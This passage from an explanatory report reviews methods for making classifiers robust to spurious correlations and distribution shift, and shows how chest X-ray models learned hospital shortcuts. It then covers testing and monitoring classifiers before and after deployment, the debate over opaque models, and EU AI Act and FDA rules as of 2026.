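All these methods need group labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training. When Idrissi and colleagues made these choices by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ERM, 10.4 for subsampling and 14.9 for Group DRO. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. Differences in how models are chosen may also help explain why published figures vary so much. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 60.0% in one of these studies and 85.5% in another, a larger difference than the improvement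 reported for most new methods. It is therefore much more informative to compare methods within one study than across studies.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) first train a network on all the training data with empirical risk minimization. They then replace its last layer with a new one fitted to a small, group-balanced set of held-out examples, leaving the other layers unchanged. Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, but lowered average accuracy by about four points on both.

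The method works because a network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network on images where the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network's features therefore contained information about the bird, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. This is compatible with the simplicity bias that Shah and colleagues found, because their main tests measured which features the networks used, not which features the networks represented.

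Sometimes the core feature is missing. When each image paired a photograph with a simpler handwritten digit that always matched its class, retraining could not recover the photograph's class well. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that networks can discard important properties before the last layer, and improve worst-group accuracy by retraining on features from all the layers. The balanced examples used for retraining should also be new to the network, since retraining changed little when Delzer and Bender reused images the network had memorised.

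Last-layer retraining also gives developers a limited view into the network. The new layer is a linear model, and Kirichenko and colleagues use a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero, so developers can list the features it uses. But each feature is still the output of a deep network, so *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) maps which parts of an image activate individual neurons in that layer.

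### Memorisation-aware training

Bayat and colleagues designed memorisation-aware training (MAT) to find the exceptions to a shortcut without group labels. The method relies on a network being unable to memorise exceptions it has not trained on.

1. Split the training data at random into two halves and train a helper network on each, in a way that encourages it to rely on shortcuts.
2. Have each helper predict the classes of the examples in the half it has not seen.
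3. Correct these predictions for the helpers' typical mistakes, using a table of how often each predicted class goes with each true class.
4. Train a new network on all the data, but add the logarithm of the corrected probability to its score for each class before computing the loss.

Suppose a helper assigns a waterbird on land a 10% probability of being a waterbird, and the correction leaves this value unchanged. If the new network gives both classes a score of zero, ordinary cross-entropy is 0.69. MAT adds ln 0.1 to the waterbird score and ln 0.9 to the landbird score, which raises the loss to 2.30. For a waterbird on water that the helper assigns a 90% probability, the loss is 0.11. The shift already accounts for what the background can predict, so the new network reduces its loss most by learning what the helpers missed.

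The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. Validation labels are group labels on held-out data, which the researchers used to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 86.5 | 88.3 |
| ERM | Validation only | 72.6 | 47.2 |
| MAT | Validation only | 88.1 | 90.5 |
| ERM | None | 66.4 | 54.3 |
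| MAT | None | 88.1 | 89.9 |

MAT did slightly better than Group DRO with far less information, probably in large part because of the helper models. An earlier method uses these models' mistakes to guess the groups and then applies Group DRO. Without any group labels, it scored 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments, it scored 72.2%, compared with 68.1% for MAT and 67.2% for ERM.

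MAT was also less accurate on familiar data, averaging 90.4% on Waterbirds compared with 97.3% for ERM with validation labels. It could also do harm when many labels are wrong, because the helpers' predictions would disagree with most of the wrong labels, and MAT would presumably give those examples more weight in training the new network.

### Invariance penalties

When developers have data from several domains but don't know which features are spurious, they can look for features that behave the same way in every domain. Such methods add a penalty to ordinary training:

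average loss + λ × (difference between domains).

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe three influential methods. CORAL makes the mean and covariance of the network's features similar across domains. DANN trains a second network to identify the domain from the features, and trains the first network to produce features that make this difficult. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains the network to produce features for which the same linear classifier is best in every domain.

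Invariant risk minimization (IRM) could in principle stop a classifier from using ink markings as a shortcut. If ink matches the diagnosis 95% of the time in one hospital and 80% in another, its best weight is about 2.9 in the first and 1.4 in the second, while the best weight for shape is 1.7 in both. IRM requires a single classifier to be optimal in both hospitals, so the classifier must ignore the ink. But if both hospitals mark lesions in the same way, ink appears as invariant as shape, and IRM's penalty does not discourage the classifier from using it.

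Matching features can also remove useful information. Suppose 50% of patients are sick in one hospital and 10% in another. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both, any classifier that uses them flags the same share of patients as sick in each. The two hospitals' error rates then add up to at least 40 percentage points, so their average is at least 20%. A variant of DANN avoids this by matching features separately within each class.

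### How much do these methods gain over ordinary training?

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested nine training methods on seven image collections, training 45,900 networks under equal conditions. Standard training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), averaged 67.0% accuracy on unseen domains. The best alternative, CORAL, reached 67.2%, while DANN reached 66.4% and IRM 66.0%. ERM also beat the best earlier published results. The researchers attribute this mainly to a larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning, which also improve accuracy on familiar data.

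The average across the seven collections hides a large difference on one of them, a set of coloured digits in which the link between colour and label changes between domains. IRM was designed for this problem. When the researchers chose settings using data from the training domains, ERM scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8%. When they used data from the test domain, ERM scored 58.5% and IRM 70.2%. IRM's penalty therefore improved on ERM only when the settings were chosen using data from the new domain.

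Results from recent benchmarks are mostly similar. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports average accuracies across four image collections of 59.8% for ERM, 58.1% for CORAL, and 52.2% for both IRM and DANN. Some newer methods did better, and the best one using the same ResNet-50 network reached 61.9%. ERM also reached 61.9% with a small vision transformer.

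*A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports that its method scored 0.8 to 3.0 points below empirical risk minimization (ERM) on four image collections. The paper does not claim that ERM is better, because with only four collections its main test gives p = 0.125 even when all the differences have the same sign.

Results outside ordinary photographs are more varied. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks that combine inputs such as video and sound. They conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ERM. That fits their results on sentiment, where the best method scored 66.6% and ERM 65.6%, but understates the gain on motor faults, where the best method scored 78.2% and ERM 69.9%. It is hard to know which method to choose, because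 one that did especially well on kitchen videos fell slightly below ERM on motor faults. All the methods also scored far lower there than networks trained on the target domain itself, which scored 99.9%.

*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026) reports more than 410,000 experiments on recognising activities such as walking from a phone's motion sensors. Twelve alternatives to standard training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), rarely beat it consistently. Changing the network's architecture helped more, and combining changes to architecture, pretraining and objective often worked better than any one of these alone. But developers have to choose between versions of the network without using data from the new setting. Versions chosen this way achieved only 53% of the available gain when the dataset changed, and 26% when the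 phone moved to another part of the body.

These gains are much smaller than the improvements of 20 to 40 points on Waterbirds and CelebA, probably mostly because developers in those experiments know which feature is spurious, or at least have examples in which it fails. Someone training on photographs and sketches for use on cartoons has to guess what will change.

The table summarises the methods, using worst-group accuracy as evidence of how well each one handles changes in how common each group is. "Not tested" marks effects that none of the studies above measured directly. The evidence on opacity comes almost entirely from small networks.

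| Method | Overfitting | Dependence on training distribution | Opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Reduces it if strong enough | Helps if the cause is overfitting; can hurt rare groups | Made the learned rule clearer in one small network |
| Early stopping | Reduces it when labels are noisy | Can hurt rare groups under ERM | Depends on whether the network learns the rule first |
| Dropout | Meant to reduce it; default settings still allow a perfect fit | Not tested separately | Not tested |
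| Data augmentation | Reduces it | Helps if it varies the spurious feature | Not tested |
| Label cleaning | Reduces harm from wrong labels | May help; can delete useful exceptions | May leave fewer exceptions to store; not tested directly |
| More data, same source | Reduces it | Often little help with a strong shortcut | Features were more readable in one game-playing study |
| More sources | Effect not isolated | Helps if the sources break the shortcut | Not tested |
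| Broad pretraining | Effect not isolated | Helps mainly on images it already represents well | Not tested |
| Group DRO | Needs strong regularisation | Large gains for known groups | Not tested |
| Subsampling | Discards data; average error can rise | Large gains for known groups | Not tested |
| Last-layer retraining | Average accuracy falls slightly | Large gains if the core feature is present | Last layer becomes easier to read |
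| Invariance penalties | Effect not isolated | Little or no average gain over ERM | Not tested |
| MAT | Less memorisation, but lower average accuracy | Large gains on two image datasets, smaller on text | Not tested |

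## What should be tested before and after a classifier is deployed?

Developers need to test a classifier on data from the training distribution that was held out from development, on data from the places that will use it, and on subgroups within those places. Users need to keep checking it after release. Each check can miss failures that another would catch. Studies of chest X-rays show that these failures can be large, although they tested research models and did not record harm to patients.

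### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one neural network to detect pneumonia on combined NIH and Mount Sinai images. The table shows its AUROC on new images.

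| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did much better on the pooled images than on either hospital's images alone, probably because it could tell the hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's. By the study's figures, about 92% of the test images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. Ranking the images by hospital alone would therefore give an AUROC of 0.86, without using any medical information from them. Among all pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without, this ranking puts about 74% in the right order and leaves 25% tied, with each tie counting as half. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals.

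The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 happened because the hospital shortcut no longer helped in Indiana. The network detected pneumonia about as well there as it did within Mount Sinai. The Indiana figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

In another experiment, Zech and colleagues varied only the link between hospital and disease. They drew 10,000 patients from each of the two training hospitals and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUROC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

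Overfitting does not explain these results, because the researchers stopped training when performance on held-out data stopped improving, and every figure comes from images the networks had not seen. Training and testing within one hospital would not necessarily prevent the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish with 100% accuracy between portable X-rays taken on the wards and those taken in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%).

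DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied a more extreme case. Early in the pandemic, many developers took COVID-19 images from one collection and all their other images from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. Networks trained this way lost half their predictive performance at new hospitals. The drop persisted with smaller models, so network size does not explain it.

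The researchers edited the images to find out what the networks used. X-rays often carry a small marker that shows left or right, and its style differed between the collections. In one example, moving the marker from a COVID-19 image onto a negative one multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. Only about four of 1,000 swaps of randomly chosen patches had a larger effect.

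Some shortcuts also worked at the new hospitals. For instance, the patient's position in the image differed between positive and negative images in both of the study's datasets. A test at a new hospital can therefore overstate how well a classifier recognises disease.

These failures seem to have done little direct harm. In an account by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave said it was safe to assume that the COVID-19 models were rarely or never used clinically. At least one had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether doctors used it for patients. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) later found that results on data from several hospitals contradicted the original reports, many of which gave AUROCs above 0.90.

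More recent work suggests that the problem is not limited to pandemic datasets. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, trained networks to recognise five conditions in chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital, then blacked out parts of the test images. For every condition, the networks did better on images without the lungs than on images showing only the lungs. The comparison is imperfect because signs of disease can extend beyond the outline of the lungs, and blacked-out images look unlike the training data. But a network trained and tested on images with a box over the lungs blacked out still had an AUROC of 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.60.

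Retinal images gave a more reassuring result. Networks trained to detect glaucoma scored 0.78 when given images of only the optic disc, which doctors examine for signs of the disease, and close to chance when the disc was missing. This kind of test is useful because a developer can run it without knowing what the shortcut might be, as long as they know where the disease should be visible.

### When fewer patients are ill

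Label shift can make a classifier's positive results much less reliable, as in the earlier example of a town where few people were sick. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy ones (its specificity). Among 1,000 patients at a specialist clinic where 30% are ill, it flags 270 ill patients and 70 healthy ones, so a positive result is right 79% of the time. Among 1,000 patients at a general practice where 5% are ill, it flags 45 ill patients and 95 healthy ones, so a positive result is right only 32% of the time. The shift gap is still zero, because the classifier is 90% accurate in both places.

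If only the share of ill patients has changed, developers can correct the classifier's probabilities without retraining it. They multiply the predicted odds of illness by

(0.05 / 0.95) / (0.30 / 0.70) ≈ 0.12,

which is the odds of illness in the general practice divided by the odds in the clinic. A predicted probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. These become about 0.49 to 1, or 33%. The correction assumes that ill patients look the same in both places. If patients at the general practice have milder disease, the classifier may also miss more of them, and changing the odds will not fix that.

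Zech and colleagues' results show both kinds of change. They set each network's threshold separately at each hospital so that it caught about 95% of pneumonia cases. For a network trained at Mount Sinai, 48.2% of positive results were correct there, but only 1.4% were correct at NIH. Its specificity also fell, from 43.2% to 17.5%. Even if specificity had stayed the same, the lower rate of pneumonia at NIH alone would have reduced the 48.2% to about 2%.

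### Checks before release

To check for overfitting, developers need an untouched test set that shares no patients with the training data. The NIH collection has 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, so splitting it image by image would put many patients in both sets. Zech and colleagues split the data by patient instead. Even with this split, the test measures performance only at the hospitals that supplied the training data.

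Developers can also check a dataset for shortcuts before training on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses classifiers that each respond to one suspected shortcut, such as image sharpness or contrast. If one of them can tell a collection's COVID-19 images from its other images, the collection contains that shortcut. This happened with COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not with three collections curated by medical professionals. The method can't rule out shortcuts that nobody has built a classifier for.

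To test for dependence on the training distribution, developers need data from new sites, with separate results for each hospital, type of scanner and group of patients. The main difficulty is finding enough ill patients. Developers need about 860 of them to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. If 1% of patients have pneumonia, as in the Indiana data, they would have to collect about 86,000 X-rays, and far more to get the same precision for every subgroup. With 39 cases, the margin of error is about nine points. A test that finds no loss of accuracy at a new site may therefore have been too small to detect one.

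A hospital can also run a classifier on its own patients for a trial period without showing the results to doctors. This measures the classifier's accuracy on the population it would be used for, but not how doctors will respond to it.

### Checks after release

Patients, scanners and treatments change, so a classifier that passed every test may become less accurate later. The easiest way to monitor it is to track its inputs and outputs, such as the share of patients it flags. This requires no confirmed diagnoses, but the results can be ambiguous. In the specialist clinic above, the classifier flags 34% of patients. If that falls to 14%, the share of ill patients may have dropped from 30% to 5% while the classifier works as well as before. Or 30% may still be ill, and a new scanner may have reduced the classifier's sensitivity from 90% to 23%.

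Confirmed diagnoses would distinguish these explanations, but hospitals often follow up flagged patients more closely than cleared ones. At the general practice, the classifier clears 860 of 1,000 patients, and five of those 860 are ill. A doctor who re-examined 100 of the cleared patients at random would have a 54% chance of finding none of the five. Treatment can also hide the classifier's successes, because a warning that leads a doctor to prevent an illness may look like a false alarm in the records.

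Calibration checks compare predicted probabilities with how often the outcome occurs. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% are ill. These checks can reveal label shift, because it changes how often patients with the same predicted risk are ill. When Zech and colleagues compared hospitals, they found calibration slopes ranging from 0.047 to 10.4, where 1 is ideal.

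Good calibration does not show that a classifier is useful. At the general practice, a classifier that gave every patient a 5% risk would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell ill patients from healthy ones. Average calibration can also hide errors in subgroups. A predicted risk of 20% may be right on average even if the real risk is 10% for women and 30% for men.

A classifier with abstention passes a case to a person when its confidence is below some limit. This works only if the classifier tends to be less confident when it is wrong, and a distribution shift can change that. In the invented lesion example, the best rule for the original clinics calls every lesion harmless when it is used where nobody draws ink. It is 77% confident in that answer for lesions with a cancerous shape and 99% confident for the rest.

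If the rule refers every case below 90% confidence to a doctor, the doctor in the new clinic sees 85% of the cancers, but with a limit of 75% the doctor sees none. A developer might well have chosen the lower limit based on the original clinics' data, because the higher one would have sent 18.5% of those clinics' lesions to a doctor. Neither limit would catch the remaining 15% of cancers, which the rule classifies as harmless with 99% confidence.

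### Is tested reliability enough?

Researchers disagree about whether tests can justify using a classifier that nobody can read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that people should use readable models for decisions such as bail and medical treatment. She particularly objects to post-hoc explanations, because an explanation that agrees with a network 90% of the time is wrong about the network in the other 10% of cases, and one that always agreed could replace the network. She also argues that readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful features.

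The philosopher Alex John London takes the opposite view of medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), arguing that careful testing should take priority over explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories have also led doctors to use treatments that did harm.

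Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), argue that people can have good reasons to trust an opaque method, such as successful validation and a good record in use. They add that this trust doesn't automatically justify a doctor acting on the result.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude from their X-ray results that developers should be required to use explanation methods before a classifier reaches patients, because external tests can miss shortcuts. That is a good reason to look for shortcuts, but explanations can miss them too, as Adebayo and colleagues showed in experiments with planted signals. Zech and colleagues found out that the emergency department's scanners stored images with inverted colours only by looking through the images.

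London's comparison with drugs is limited because a classifier's input, unlike an aspirin tablet, varies between hospitals with the scanner and the way staff position patients. Evidence that a classifier is reliable therefore probably applies to fewer places and goes out of date sooner than evidence about a drug. The case for readable models is stronger where testing is difficult. For example, a court that refuses someone bail never learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released.

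A recent trial shows how much testing can establish about an opaque system. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on about 106,000 Swedish women randomly assigned to two kinds of breast screening. In one group, software scored each examination for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images. In the other, two radiologists read the images without the software.

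Radiologists using the software detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the other group, and gave no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common, but this difference was not statistically significant. The rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings matters because screening can detect a higher share of cancers by finding more slow-growing ones, while missing just as many dangerous ones.

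Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between the women explain the higher detection rate, and the researchers did not need to know which patterns the software used. But the result applies to particular software, used by these radiologists in Swedish screening. Performance could differ with other scanners, less experienced radiologists, a different mix of patients or a new version of the software.

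### What the law requires in December 2026

Many of these checks resemble requirements that the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets for high-risk systems. Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and must reflect the setting where people will use the system. Providers must ensure an appropriate level of accuracy, state it in the instructions and monitor the system after release. Users must be able to interpret the system's outputs, but Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI in Healthcare* that the Act does not require any particular explanation method. They also say that explanations do not replace validation.

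These requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them when it amended the Act in July. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay allows time to publish technical standards on how to comply.

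Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that providers no longer have to follow a European Commission template when they plan their monitoring. Some transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. They mostly require organisations to tell people when they are dealing with AI, for example when a system is trying to recognise their emotions. The rules do not require an explanation of how a classifier reached its decision.

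The AI Act's rules for medical devices could still change. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* concluded, after a political agreement in May 2026, that these devices fall under the high-risk rules. But there is a separate plan, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) explains that under this plan the devices would stay within the Act but no longer have to meet its high-risk requirements, although the Commission could add specific rules later. BEUC's open letter *The AI Act must keep regulating AI embedded medical devices* (July 2026) urged legislators to reject the change. Separate EU laws on medical devices already require clinical evidence and monitoring after sale.

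In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical classifiers mainly under its general rules for devices. Makers usually bring a device to market by showing that it is as safe and effective as one already on sale. For the riskiest devices, they must provide direct evidence of safety and effectiveness.

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that makers of AI-enabled devices use test data independent of the training data, for example from different clinical sites. It also recommends that they report results for relevant groups of patients, describe the model's limitations and plan how to monitor its performance. FDA guidance is not legally binding, and this draft does not require a readable model. A 2022 law lets makers ask the FDA to approve a plan for future updates, including how they will test them. They then don't need a new application for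 each update the plan covers.
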